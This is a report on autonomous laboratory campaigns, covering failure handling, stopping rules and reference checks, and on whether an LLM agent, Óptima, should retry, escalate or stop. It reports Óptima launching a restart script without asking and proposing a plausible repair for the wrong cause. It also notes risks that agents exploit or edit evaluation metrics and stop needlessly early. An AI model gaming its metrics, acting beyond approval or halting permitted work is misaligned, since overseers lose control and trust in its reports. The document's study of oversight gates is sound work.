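Möller and colleagues also connected Óptima to RAISE, a platform that mixes liquids and uses images to measure their contact angle (the angle at which a droplet's edge meets the surface it sits on). The operator wanted a mixture of water, ethanol and the detergent SDS with a contact angle within 1° of 65°. The mixture could contain up to 60% ethanol and up to 1% SDS.

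Two starting mixtures from the literature gave contact angles of 71.4° and 72.7°. The optimiser's first two suggestions brought the best angle down to 70.3°, and the operator approved ten more runs. One of these was 60% ethanol, which RAISE rejected because it can guarantee a mixture only up to half the concentration of each stock solution, or 50% for pure ethanol. The operator's instructions had left out this limit. The campaign program recorded every failed run, including this one, as an angle of 180°, the theoretical value for a droplet that doesn't wet the surface.

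The next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol, and none of them improved on 70.3°.

The operator then gave Óptima the mixing limit. Óptima lowered the maximum to 50% and started a second campaign from the 13 valid results, without the false one. The best angle fell to 68.6°, at 32% ethanol, within two runs. Five more runs gave three valid results and two failures. Both failed mixtures contained 30 to 36% ethanol, and for each RAISE returned no angle and a message to retry the experiment. The program again recorded each failure as 180°, the worst possible result, at an ethanol content close to that of the best valid result.

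The backlight had shifted slightly relative to the droplet, so the image software could no longer trace the outline reliably. The experimentalist found the cause, but nobody told Óptima during the campaign. When Óptima reviewed the results, it still identified the 180° values as the problem. It proposed a third campaign that kept the 18 valid results from the first two. After a failed measurement, the program would repeat the same mixture up to twice. If neither repeat produced an angle, it would log the failure and give the optimiser no value.

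The third campaign completed five runs without a failed measurement, so nothing triggered the new rule. The best angle was 68.1°. There was time for one last measurement, and Óptima chose the maximum of 50% ethanol, which gave 67.8°.

The eight low-ethanol suggestions are good but not conclusive evidence that the false value misdirected the search, because the ethanol limit changed at the same time as the false value disappeared. The explanation is numerically plausible, though. The optimiser scored each mixture by its distance from 65°. The real results mentioned above were 5 to 8° away, and the false one was 115° away. Optimisation software usually divides results by their standard deviation before fitting the surrogate model. If 13 valid results are about 7° from the target on average, adding one that is 115° away raises the standard deviation from a degree or two to about 28°. A real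 improvement of 2° then counts as only 0.07 standard deviations, which the surrogate can hardly distinguish from noise.

RAISE makes about one measurement a minute, so eight misdirected runs cost little. On RoboChem-Flex they would have taken a working day.

### Missing, infeasible or bad

The program used one number for events that need different records:

| Record | Example | What the optimiser should get | What to do next |
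|---|---|---|---|
| Missing measurement: there is no valid reading, and the conditions may be fine | The backlight moved | No value | Repeat the run a limited number of times, then set the conditions aside |
| Infeasible condition: the apparatus cannot carry out the recipe | 60% ethanol | A limit on the search | Never repeat it |
| Bad result: a valid reading of a poor outcome | No product in a sound spectrum | The measured value | Carry on |

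Run R0044, the first valid run of the July campaign on RoboChem-Flex, had a yield of zero, which could have been a bad result or a missing measurement. At the operator's prompting, Óptima examined the raw spectrum. It found only noise around −58 ppm, where the product should appear, but a strong signal at −76.5 ppm, possibly from a compound related to one of the reagents. The slug had therefore reached the spectrometer and the spectrometer was detecting fluorine, so the zero was a real result. A blank spectrum would have suggested a missing slug or a broken instrument.

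After every run, a program could check the spectrum and accept a yield of zero only if it also contained a signal that should appear whatever the yield. This check would use no reagents.

Readings that fail a quality check can look like valid results. If the program had accepted the yields from the overly wide NMR peaks in the July campaign, the surrogate would have rated two of the best conditions found so far at little more than half their real yield.

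Leaving out failed measurements can also mislead, because some conditions cause the failures. For example, a foaming mixture might distort every droplet. According to Chen and colleagues, the choice after a failure is whether to retry, adjust the protocol or avoid a region that fails systematically. The program should therefore log failed conditions so that someone can see whether the failures cluster.

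A cluster of failures still doesn't reveal their cause. For its last measurement on RAISE, Óptima avoided the high-SDS mixtures because two of them had returned no angle. It had removed the false values from the surrogate, but it still treated a backlight problem as a possible property of the mixture. Checking the camera would have settled the question, but Óptima had no way to do that.

### Floor padding and failure classifiers

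Sometimes the conditions themselves cause a failure, and the optimiser should then get some information about it. *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth* (2022) proposes a simple method called floor padding. If run *n* fails, the software records the worst value observed so far:

*y*ₙ = min(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

Floor padding assumes that higher values are better. The optimiser then tends to avoid conditions near the failure, and the padded value stays within the range of real results. If the worst angle so far on RAISE had been 72.7°, floor padding would have put the 60% mixture about 8° from the target instead of 115°. The method needs at least one valid result, so it cannot handle a failure in the first run.

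The alternative is a classifier, a second model that predicts the probability that a run will succeed. The optimiser often multiplies that probability by the expected improvement, which is the surrogate's predicted average gain over the best result so far. Suppose condition A has an expected improvement of 4 percentage points and a 30% chance of success, while condition B has an expected improvement of 2 points and a 90% chance. The scores are 1.2 and 1.8, so the optimiser picks B.

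*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, describes simulated tests of floor padding with and without a classifier. Floor padding alone improved the results faster, and adding a classifier made the search more cautious. A cautious search is worth the delay if a failure clogs the reactor, but probably not if it wastes one droplet. In a real test of floor padding, researchers grew thin films of strontium ruthenate, a magnetic oxide. After 35 runs, they had strained films with the highest transport quality (a measure of how well they conduct) reported for that type of film.

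*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of combining a classifier with the surrogate when nobody knows in advance which conditions will fail. The possible causes it lists include failed syntheses, unstable materials and unexpected equipment failures. A classifier should be trained on equipment failures only if the experimental conditions cause them, as when a thick liquid blocks a tube. A classifier trained on the two RAISE failures would have predicted failure at 30 to 36% ethanol, where the best results were. Floor padding would have done less damage there than a value of 180°, but it would still have marked a promising region as the worst known. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* likewise warns that a missing output caused by a measurement or equipment problem does not necessarily mean poor performance.

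Two of Möller and colleagues' other campaigns, in which each run was a calculation, illustrate the difference. One searched for porous crystals made from a framework type, a node and a connecting piece. Only 420 of the 2,800 combinations fitted together. The program recorded a zero for each impossible combination it tried, and the optimiser learned to avoid them. One of the first nine candidates could be built, compared with 14 of the 21 the optimiser chose. The penalty worked because impossible combinations stay impossible, but half of the 30 runs were still wasted. Óptima then rebuilt the search as a list of 109 valid combinations, and all 50 further runs succeeded.

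The other campaign searched for cobalt catalysts. Eight of 14 calculations failed, seven of them because the computed structure had not settled into its final shape, and the program recorded a heavy penalty for each failure. Eight of the optimiser's ten suggestions had the same linker, a part of the molecule, although only a quarter of the candidates had that linker. Möller and colleagues call this the correct response, since only that linker had produced successful results. It avoided failed runs, but a calculation that fails to settle is not evidence of a poor catalyst, so better candidates with other linkers may have gone untested. Óptima recommended better starting structures and a better calculation method before any more runs. This was sound advice, because further runs would mostly have shown where the calculation works and where it fails.

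### Five zeros in a row

A streak of poor results can mean the instrument has failed. In the July campaign, the operator asked Óptima to stop if the spectrometer found no peak, or the yield stayed at zero, for five or six runs in a row. Óptima set the limit at five. Möller and colleagues reason that such a streak would suggest a malfunction more than an unproductive part of the search space.

Whether that is true depends on how common zeros are in a healthy campaign. If each run has a probability *p* of giving zero and the runs are independent, the expected number of separate streaks of at least *k* zeros in *n* runs is

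*p*ᵏ[1 + (*n* − *k*)(1 − *p*)].

The 1 in the brackets is for a streak that starts with the first run. A streak can also start at any of the *n* − *k* later positions, but only if the run before it was not a zero, which has probability 1 − *p*.

Möller and colleagues compare the July campaign with a human-directed one on the same reaction, in which 27 of 50 runs gave zero. With *p* = 0.54 and *k* = 5, the formula gives 1.0 expected streaks, and an exact calculation gives a 68% chance of at least one. The rule would probably have stopped that campaign even with every instrument working, though it eventually reached a yield of 70.9%. In the July campaign, 2 of the 23 runs in the final record gave zero, which lowers the expected number of streaks to about 0.00009 and makes a false stop extremely unlikely.

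However, the final record leaves out the runs from the overnight crash onwards, which the technician advised discarding. Those runs included three zeros, in the sequence 0, 0, 45.8 and 0%. There were never more than two zeros in a row, so the rule was not triggered during the one stretch in which something was probably wrong, and a different failure stopped the campaign.

To keep the expected number of false streaks below 0.05, the human-directed campaign would have needed a limit of ten and the July campaign a limit of three. Nobody knows the rate of zeros before a campaign starts, so a fixed limit is largely a guess.

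A rule that counts zeros within a window can catch a streak of zeros even when another result interrupts it. Stopping after three zeros in any four consecutive runs would have caught the July problem. Before the crash, 2 of 21 valid runs had given zero. At that rate, the chance of at least three zeros in a given set of four runs is about 0.3%. However, the rule was chosen after seeing the data. It would also be useless in the human-directed campaign, where the same chance is 37%.

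### Why the runs are not independent

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of giving a zero, regardless of earlier results, but the optimiser uses each result to choose the next conditions. It usually moves away after a zero, which makes long streaks of zeros rarer. During deliberate exploration, as in Pilon and colleagues' 21 runs with a raised β, it may visit one poor region after another, which makes long streaks more common. Zeros are much less surprising during such exploration than close to the best known conditions.

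The surrogate's predictions give a better test. If it predicts a yield of 45% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a yield of zero is 4.5 standard deviations below the prediction. If it predicts 10% with a standard deviation of 15 points, a zero is less than one standard deviation below and needs no explanation. A program could pause when, for instance, three results in a row fall more than two standard deviations below their predictions. If the predictions were well calibrated and the errors independent, this would happen by chance about once in 80,000 sets of three.

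With only 20 or 30 results, the stated uncertainty can be far too small, which would make false pauses more frequent. Chen and colleagues argue that when conditions drift, calibrated uncertainty matters more than accuracy. A laboratory can check calibration by counting how often results in its earlier campaigns fell outside the predicted range.

Even a very surprising result of zero could have a chemical cause, such as a reagent that precipitates above a certain concentration. To tell a broken instrument from poor chemistry, the laboratory has to measure something whose correct result is already known.

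### Reference samples

On RoboChem-Flex, the robot could keep a vial of a stable fluorine compound at a known concentration and send some of it through the system with the lamp off. This tests the sampling robot, the pumps and the spectrometer. Repeating an earlier run tests all of these plus the reagents and the lamp.

| Known compound | Repeated run | Likely reason for the zeros |
|---|---|---|
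| Normal | Normal | The new conditions are poor |
| Normal | Low | The reagents, lamp or heater |
| Wrong | Low or missing | The sampling robot, pumps or spectrometer |

After the first two zeros on 27 July, the program could have repeated run R0067, which had given a 58.8% yield. A similar yield would have been evidence that the zeros were real, while another zero would have been a reason to pause and ask the technician to check the vials. The test would have taken about an hour, whereas the five-zero rule needed three more runs before it could apply.

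One normal reference run doesn't rule out an intermittent fault. The 45.8% result came between zeros, so a reference run at that moment might have passed. If a fault affects half of all runs, a single reference run misses it half the time, and two in a row both miss it 25% of the time.

A repeat can also show how much data to discard, as it can after a leak. The discarded July runs included the retry of R0068, which gave 54.5%. After the refill, R0075 gave 52.3% under almost the same conditions, with a residence time about three minutes shorter. The retry's result was therefore probably sound, and the trouble probably began after that run.

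Reference samples are also the best way to catch slow drift. Chen and colleagues note that instruments drift, reagents age and room conditions change, so an optimiser that assumes fixed conditions can get worse over time. Suppose a degrading stock solution lowers the true yield of a recipe by half a percentage point per run. After 20 runs, new conditions look ten points worse than equally good ones tested at the start. No single result looks wrong, but a reference sample run at the start and then every ten runs would show the decline, with yields of 55%, 50% and 45%.

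Setting the alarm limits requires knowing how much a reference normally varies. On RAISE, three measurements of the same mixture gave 73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°, a standard deviation of 1.2°. With so few readings, the true standard deviation could be anywhere between about 0.6° and 8°. Ten readings with the same spread would narrow this range to between 0.8° and 2.2°, which is worth the ten minutes they would take at one measurement per minute. A common rule in manufacturing is to stop when a reference is more than three standard deviations from its usual value, which happens by chance in about 0.3% of checks.

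The laboratory needs a blank, such as a run of the light-driven reaction with the lamp off, to detect contamination that makes every yield too high. References that should give a high yield will not reveal it. If the spectrometer detects product in the blank, that product may have come from the previous slug.

### Spent budgets and uncertain targets

A campaign can also stop because it has reached its goal or can't reach it. The simplest rule is a budget. The first part of the July campaign was to end after 20 successful experiments, not counting failed runs. This rule sets the amount of data but doesn't limit the time. For the night of 26 July, Óptima estimated that 10 to 13 runs would fit before the operator's deadline if nothing went wrong, and recommended eight measurements with up to three retries each. In the worst case that is 32 runs, which would have taken more than a day. A budget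 of successful experiments therefore also needs a limit on total attempts or hours.

Another simple rule is to stop when a result reaches the target. On RAISE, one reading between 64 and 66° would have ended the campaign. But if readings have a standard deviation of 1.2°, a mixture whose true angle is 67° has about a 20% chance of producing such a reading and ending the campaign with the wrong mixture. Over many runs this becomes likely, because the program checks the rule after every measurement and stops at the first reading in range.

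Averaging four readings of a promising mixture before stopping would lower the chance of accepting the 67° mixture to about 5%, while a mixture at exactly 65° would pass 90% of the time. On RoboChem-Flex, the three extra readings would take three hours, so the laboratory might accept a larger risk or test only the final candidate this way.

The same uncertainty applies when a target seems out of reach. Óptima concluded that 65° was probably unattainable with these ingredients after a reading of 67.8° at the highest possible ethanol concentration. More ethanol lowered the angle, but the mixture already contained the maximum, and adding SDS beyond about 0.6% had little effect. Óptima recommended repeating the best mixture and, if the repeats confirmed a minimum near 67 or 68°, adding a third ingredient or changing the detergent. Stopping the optimiser was sensible because more runs in the same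 range were unlikely to reach 65°. The repeats were also important because the conclusion rested on a single reading at the edge of the range.

### When gains flatten

Deciding whether to stop is harder when a campaign is still improving, but only slowly. In one of their computer campaigns, Möller and colleagues searched 364 phosphines, molecules that bind to a metal catalyst, for good compromises between several properties. Óptima recommended stopping after 8 starting candidates and 20 chosen by the optimiser, because the gains were shrinking. The operator overrode the recommendation and ordered 20 more.

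Those 20 contributed only about 7% of the hypervolume, a measure of how much of the range of possible outcomes is matched or beaten by the results so far. By that measure, Óptima was right. But the last 20 also contributed most of the late growth in the set of best compromises, which rose from 3 molecules to 17 over the whole campaign, so a chemist who wanted a choice of molecules had good reason to continue. Each calculation also took a median of only 19 seconds, whereas 20 more runs on RoboChem-Flex would have occupied the robot for most of a day.

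The outcome of a rule such as "stop when the gain is below 1%" depends on how many runs the gain is measured over. A gain of 7% over 20 runs averages 0.35% per run, which is below the threshold, but about 1.8% per five runs, which is above it. The laboratory has to fix both the percentage and the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, someone who wants to continue can change either one until the rule allows it.

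Counting runs since the last improvement is no more reliable. The human-directed campaign on RoboChem-Flex reached 63.9% at run 10 and did not beat that until run 29. A limit of 15 runs without improvement would have ended it at run 25 and lost seven percentage points of yield. Pilon and colleagues' 21 runs with a raised β, apparently from the same campaign, were a second stretch without improvement. Continuing was worthwhile in the first stretch but not in the second, and a count of runs without improvement can't distinguish them.

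A lucky start causes the same problem. In a search of 1,512 molecules for a small energy gap, the first candidate had a gap of 0.227 electronvolts, and only the 37th successful calculation beat it, with 0.223. The best result barely improved, but the optimiser was working well. The molecules it chose had an average gap of 0.302 electronvolts, compared with 0.429 for the five starting molecules.

### A stopping rule based on possible gain

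What matters for the decision is how much the search could still gain. Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2022) developed a rule for this in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, which is about tuning machine-learning models. Adapted to a reaction yield, the rule compares the most optimistic prediction anywhere in the search space with a cautious estimate of the best condition tested so far:

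possible gain = max over all *x* of [μ(*x*) + βσ(*x*)] − max over tested *x* of [μ(*x*) − βσ(*x*)].

The campaign stops when the possible gain is smaller than the measurement error, because the laboratory could no longer reliably detect an improvement. In the original application, that error comes from testing a model on different parts of its data. A chemistry laboratory could use the variation between repeated runs.

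Suppose repeated runs vary by 3 percentage points. The best tested condition has a cautious estimate of 54%, and the most optimistic prediction for any other condition is 63%. The possible gain of 9 points is larger than the variation between runs, so the campaign continues. Ten runs later, the figures are 55% and 57%. The campaign stops because the possible gain is now 2 points, which is smaller than that variation.

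This rule would handle both unproductive stretches of the human-directed campaign better than a simple count, provided that the surrogate's predictions for unexplored regions were still highly uncertain during the first stretch. With seven variables and 20 or 30 runs, some uncertainty will nearly always remain, so the rule may never trigger before the budget runs out. A laboratory can then raise the threshold and stop once the possible gain is no longer worth the cost of more runs.

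Any error in the surrogate also affects the rule. In the first RAISE campaign, the false 180° made mixtures with a lot of ethanol look hopeless. A stopping rule based on that surrogate could have ended the search before the best region was tested. The laboratory should therefore check the failed runs and a reference sample before it stops for lack of possible gain.

### Argonne's AI advisor

Software can also detect that a campaign is going badly and leave the decision to people. The University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* describes such a system, which a team from the university and Argonne National Laboratory used on Polybot, Argonne's self-driving laboratory for electronic materials. The advisor analyses the data as they arrive and, if performance declines, prompts the researchers to consider switching strategy or refining the range of conditions.

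The team tested the advisor on a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons. The best material had 150% higher mixed conduction than those made with the previous leading technique, and the team identified two factors behind the improvement. The gain reflects the whole collaboration between researchers and software. The university's account does not isolate the effect of the prompts or give the number of false prompts.

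A decline in performance is also ambiguous, because the optimiser may be exploring on purpose, a reagent may be degrading, or the search may have moved into a poor region. A new strategy helps only in the last case. If a reagent is degrading, a new strategy would keep producing false results. A useful prompt would therefore include the latest reference measurement and compare recent results with the surrogate's predictions.

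Such a prompt does not justify waking anyone, but the laboratory should decide what happens if no one answers before morning. If the reference is normal and the gains are only shrinking, the campaign can continue until it has used its budget. If the reference is wrong, the program should start no new runs and withhold from the optimiser all results obtained since the last good reference.

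## Whether an AI agent should decide to retry, escalate or stop

Many of the checks described so far need a person's judgement to read a spectrum, compare a log with a camera image, or notice that two failures have the same cause, and at night that person is asleep. Language-model agents can now read spectra, logs and program code, so a laboratory could let one make the diagnosis, and perhaps also decide whether to retry, call the operator or stop.

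### The case for fixed rules and the case for an agent

A fixed rule such as "cut the heater at 75 °C" gives the same response to the same reading every time. If it passes 60 tests, the laboratory can rely on it until someone changes the software or the wiring. An agent's response can also depend on the model version, earlier messages and the wording of its instructions. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* that wording measurably affects what agents do. Sixty passed tests are therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a rule.

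An operator can also talk an agent into changing its decision, which isn't possible with a fixed rule. In the July campaign, Óptima advised against a third attempt at one measurement because a pass by chance would be a drift away from a robust measurement policy. When the operator asked whether they could try one more time, Óptima started the retry and justified it with two facts that were already known when it advised against it. The yields from the first two attempts agreed, and the second NMR peak was only slightly too wide. The operator was entitled to order the retry, and it worked. But a fixed rule can include a retry budget, a limit on how many times the system may try again. With a budget of one retry, the operator would have had to raise the budget first, which is a more deliberate act than asking a question.

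One argument for using an agent is that it can handle faults that nobody wrote a rule for. A rule-based system can only give these faults a general response, usually a phone call to an operator. The operator often does something simple, such as opening a log, seeing that a server timed out and restarting the program. An agent can do that within minutes at 3 a.m., and repeated false alarms don't make it careless. The realistic alternative is an operator who has just woken up and has approved the last ten requests, rather than a careful expert.

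Fixed rules can also be wrong in the same way every time, like the program on RAISE that recorded every failed measurement as 180°.

Both arguments are sound, so the choice depends on how well agents diagnose faults and whether anyone notices when they get one wrong.

### What Óptima repaired by itself

The clearest repair took place in a campaign where Möller and colleagues had Óptima search for molecules for organic lasers, using quantum-chemistry calculations instead of experiments. After 16 successful calculations, Óptima widened the search from 360 to 2,592 candidates. A configuration mismatch then disrupted the evaluator, the program that scores each candidate. Óptima found the cause, patched the evaluator, checked the fix and resumed the campaign without human help. The campaign went on to 38 successful calculations.

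A retry rule would have been useless here, because a configuration error recurs on every attempt. The only alternative to the agent was a person, and a bad patch would have wasted nothing but computing time.

However, an agent that edits the evaluator could shift later scores without anyone noticing, because the evaluator defines what counts as a good candidate. Reed and colleagues recommend freezing the key metrics, because language models are known to exploit them. A laboratory could allow repairs and still keep the metric fixed by requiring the patched evaluator to reproduce the scores of several earlier candidates before the campaign resumes.

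Óptima also handled a fault in the July campaign largely alone. After run R0062, the optimisation service failed to return a suggestion within four minutes, and the program paused. Óptima confirmed that the robot was idle and that the service held 18 results and had no suggestion pending. It then wrote a script that would start only if the service was still in that state, and launched it without asking. The script evidently added no results, because the patched version that the operator later approved also started from 18. The patched version waited up to 20 minutes for a suggestion, and the campaign continued.

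This is a sensible way to let an agent retry. Óptima judged that the timeout was harmless, but ordinary code checked the state of the campaign before anything restarted. The reactor was also empty, so a misjudgement would have done little harm.

### A plausible repair for the wrong cause

Run R0042 failed because the program requested an invalid acquisition time of 1.64 seconds. The error message listed the accepted values as 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4. Óptima had the program changed to 1.6 and planned to resume as soon as the robot was ready.

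The real problem was that the request had left out the measurement protocol, so the spectrometer used its default, which measures hydrogen. The yield depends on a fluorine signal, and 1.64 seconds was the correct acquisition time for the fluorine protocol. The operator noticed the wrong protocol before the restart, and then also had to tell Óptima to undo its change to the acquisition time.

If the campaign had resumed with Óptima's fix alone, the spectrometer would probably have accepted the request and recorded a hydrogen spectrum with no peak where the product should be. The program would then have given the optimiser a yield of zero. Such false results would have looked valid, whereas the original fault had stopped the run with an error message. The five-zero rule would have caught them after five runs, or about five hours.

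Before the failure, Óptima had told the operator that the default protocol might be worth confirming, especially if the first result showed no peak. This was the right clue, but Óptima did not connect it with the error that followed.

A rule requiring one reference sample after every repair to the analysis could have prevented the damage, even if nobody knew the cause. A vial with a known fluorine compound would have given no signal under the hydrogen protocol, and the campaign would have stayed paused. An agent's repair should have to pass such a test even when the agent's explanation is convincing, because the explanation may still be wrong.

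### Evidence that the agent read only when asked

Óptima's reading of the raw spectrum from run R0044 confirmed that a yield of zero was real, and it is the best evidence that an agent can do diagnostic work a fixed rule can't. Óptima reconstructed the frequency axis from the file header, estimated the noise and confirmed that the spectrometer had run the intended 32 fluorine scans. The largest signal in the region where the product should appear was 3.7% as high as the main peak elsewhere in the spectrum and looked like noise. Óptima also recommended that the laboratory verify what the main peak was.

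However, the operator prompted every step. The monitoring program had flagged the zero as suspicious, but the operator had to ask for the full result, then whether Óptima could access the spectrum, then whether it could download the files, and finally what the files meant. By then the optimiser had continued the campaign.

A later run suggests that Óptima did not keep up the habit. R0066 also gave zero, and Óptima reported the result as apparently genuine from the summary values alone. When the operator then asked for a chemical interpretation of the campaign, Óptima suggested that 25% light might have been too weak for the reaction. That may be right, but its report cites no spectrum, and a missing slug could also have produced the zero.

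An agent can do this, but a laboratory can't assume that it will do so at the right moment. The remedy is a rule about when to look, such as the earlier suggestion to check the spectrum after every zero. After the agent has read a few such spectra, somebody can turn the method into ordinary code, which is cheaper and gives the same answer each time.

### Errors that set off no alarm

An operator caught the acquisition-time error because they happened to be reading along. A July 2026 study by Andrew Cooper and co-authors, *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, suggests that this is a general problem. According to a summary by Möller and colleagues, a language model and a team of experts each had 160 experiments to search for a catalyst formulation with 25 variables. The model concentrated on a narrow group of formulations and made silent reasoning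 errors, which only human inspection caught. The experts tried more varied formulations and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two separate runs of the model.

The experts spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning, or about 13 minutes per experiment, while the model needed about an hour in total and ran experiments at twice the rate. The model saves less time if someone has to read its reasoning to find the errors. At five minutes per experiment, that reading would take more than 13 hours.

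The study tested the choice of experiments, not the choice between retrying and stopping. It still matters for stopping because, under many proposals, the agent would call a person when it is unsure. This rule would miss silent errors, which occur without the agent being unsure.

In a study cited by Möller and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues replaced the measured outcomes in an optimisation task with randomly shuffled ones, and the agents performed about as well as before. This raises a more basic doubt, because the agents had apparently chosen experiments from general chemical knowledge and made little use of the results. That can work for choosing a promising catalyst, but an agent deciding whether a particular pump is leaking has to use the evidence, since general knowledge will nearly always point to a common fault such as a loose cable.

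Asking the agent to check its own work probably helps little. Reed and colleagues note that language models assess their own reasoning poorly. They recommend using a separate agent without access to the first agent's reasoning, preferably running on a different model. In a laboratory, the second agent could get the spectrum and the error log but not the proposed repair. Two models may still miss the same errors, so a physical reference remains the better check where one exists.

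### Acting on what actually happened

A robot also has to use evidence it gets during a run. If it drops a vial, the next action in its original plan is no longer the right one. *Labference* (2026) is a set of simulated tests for this ability. Each test measures separately whether the system chose the right action and whether it carried that action out.

The published results come from an easy weighing task. A sample of unknown mass lies on a balance, and the robot tries to bring the reading to a target by adding one weight of 10, 20, 50 or 100 grams. If the balance reads 170 grams and the target is 180, the robot has to add the 10-gram weight.

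Two of the systems were vision-language-action policies, models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Each had trained on 180 demonstrations. A GPT model controlled the third.

| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-driven system | 10 | 100% | 80% |

With four weights to choose from, picking at random would succeed 25% of the time, so the two policies did no better than chance. In the example above, π0.5 put the 100-gram weight on the balance and GR00T-N1.5 put the 50-gram weight on it. Both moved a weight successfully, so a monitor that checked only the movement would have recorded a success.

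The GPT-driven system made the right choice in all ten trials, and its two failures came from dropped weights. With only ten trials, the true rate of correct choices could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The system also needed about 30 minutes of computation per trial for about 50 seconds of movement. The simulation paused while the model was computing, but a real reaction would continue. The heater in the earlier example had four minutes before it reached its limit, so a system this slow could not have made that decision in time.

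Óptima is faster, but its program checked the robot only every three minutes. In the worst case, the agent would have received no information until three of the heater's four minutes had passed. A fixed rule therefore has to handle anything that becomes dangerous within minutes, and the agent can use the time afterwards.

*Labference* does not yet have results on whether systems recover correctly from a failed placement or stop when they should. The weighing results are relevant mainly because they separate skill from judgement. A laboratory that watches its robot handle hundreds of vials correctly learns little about whether the controller will respond correctly when a vial goes missing.

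### Limits that the agent cannot change

If agents can diagnose some faults but fail silently on others, the obvious compromise is to let them act within limits that people set. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built around an instrument for liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS), which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The 28 samples came from a screen of six oxidants for making a dye. The agent chose which samples to measure and interpreted the results.

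Before the campaign, a researcher states its purpose, and the agent drafts the limits: the objective, the measurement method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted samples. The researcher approves the limits once and separately switches on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent can measure samples without asking each time.

Each request then passes through several checks in ordinary software:

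1. The agent's own program checks that nobody has pressed the emergency stop, that the permission is on, and that the request fits the approved limits and the measurement method.
2. The database service confirms that the sample exists and creates a record of the measurement.
3. A service on the instrument's computer reserves the instrument, checks the method against a list of approved ones and confirms that the queue has room and the instrument is ready.
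4. After submission, the software checks at once whether the measurement failed to start.

If a check fails, the agent gets an error message with the reason. Another background program restarts the agent when a new result arrives, so it doesn't have to keep running overnight. The researcher can withdraw the permission or stop the agent at any time.

In the real campaign, the software refused 12 requests, all within the first 52 minutes and one before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. It flagged two samples as probable failed transfers, meaning that too little liquid had reached the well, and a third as a poor draw. Chemists later confirmed its failure assignments, and its ranking of the oxidants matched one from a conventional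 script.

That is good evidence that an agent can run an instrument overnight and recognise a bad sample. It is weaker evidence about the gate, because the software had nothing to refuse during the long stretch. The agent also injected one of the failed samples at least twice without getting usable data. Repeating the injection can't help if the well is nearly empty, and the agent had no way to refill it.

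The checks test only whether an action is permitted, so they will all pass if the agent misreads a spectrum and requests another measurement within its limits. This is acceptable because a permitted action can at worst waste a sample and some instrument time. The design would be much less reassuring if the approved actions included heating a flask.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no function for changing an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record without formal approval. The change was harmless, but Liu and colleagues report it as a weakness of their design. It also weakens the argument that fixed rules are safe from persuasion, because people can still edit the rules and will do so informally if there is no official way. A laboratory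 should therefore build a quick way to amend limits, in which a lower limit applies immediately and a higher one needs a new approval.

Reed and colleagues divide the work in a similar way in PhysKit, their framework for AI agents in experimental physics. It consists of 26 written procedures, some with scripts attached. Ordinary code calculates the metrics, runs the correctness checks and records the results, while the agent forms hypotheses and interprets the data. The researcher and the agent agree on goals and boundaries before a session. The agent may then change settings freely within a safe range. A gate holds actions that could be harmful or irreversible until the researcher approves them, and its threshold depends on how severe the risk is.

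PhysKit also guards against the opposite failure, stopping too early or too often, which Reed and colleagues describe as common among agents. A program loop calls a new agent for each round, so the campaign doesn't end just because one agent considers its work finished. In a chemistry laboratory, that loop would need to distinguish an agent that has finished its work from one that has found a leak. A stop for cause should be an explicit command that the loop obeys and the next agent cannot cancel.

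One of the framework's six case studies involved real hardware. The agent helped bring an NMR spectrometer based on a diamond sensor from an uncalibrated state to a frequency precision of about 1 hertz. Reed and colleagues leave quantitative assessment of the framework to future work, so it is not yet clear how often the gates prevent harm or interrupt unnecessarily.

### Which decisions go to rules, agents and people

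The two positions are closer than they first appear. The table lists who would make each decision under a consistent version of each.

| Decision | With fixed rules | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the heating at a temperature limit | Rule | Rule |
| Reconnect a device after a dropped connection | Rule, within a retry budget | Rule, within a retry budget |
| Judge whether a zero yield is real | Person, after the rule pauses the campaign | Agent, with a reference run if in doubt |
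| Repair a crashed campaign program | Person | Agent, after a test that the repair has to pass |
| Wake the operator for a fault that threatens only robot time | Rule | Agent |
| Wake the operator for a possible hazard | Rule | Rule, with the agent's findings in the message |
| End a campaign that has little left to gain | Rule, based on the budget or the possible gain | Agent recommends, person decides |
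| Raise a limit or a retry budget | Person | Person |
| Restart after a safety-class fault | Person | Person |

Few people who favour agents would let one decide whether to cut the heating. Möller and colleagues write that agents should stay within fixed interlocks and explicit human authorisation as they gain more control over laboratories. People disagree mainly about the rows in which the apparatus is safe and somebody has to find out what went wrong. Óptima's record in those cases is mixed but useful.

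### May an agent add caution but never remove it?

A popular compromise is to let the agent make a response more cautious but never less. For example, the agent may pause the campaign when the rules require a retry, but it can't cancel a phone call that they require. This is attractive because even a bad agent should then be no less safe than the rules alone. If the rules miss 3% of hazards and the agent independently catches half of those, the laboratory misses 1.5%.

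Needless stops add up, however. If an agent pauses a healthy campaign after 2% of runs, the chance of at least one needless pause is about 15% in a night of eight runs and 70% in a campaign of 60. An agent that tends to stop early, as Reed and colleagues describe, could easily pause more often than that. In the July campaign, the laboratory would have lost a yield of 45.1%, the second-best result up to then, if Óptima's advice against the third attempt had been binding.

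The compromise also gives up the main reason for using an agent. People wanted one because fixed rules trigger calls for problems that someone could solve by checking the camera, and an agent that can't cancel a call can't reduce the number of calls. The operator in the earlier example would still be woken at least five times a week.

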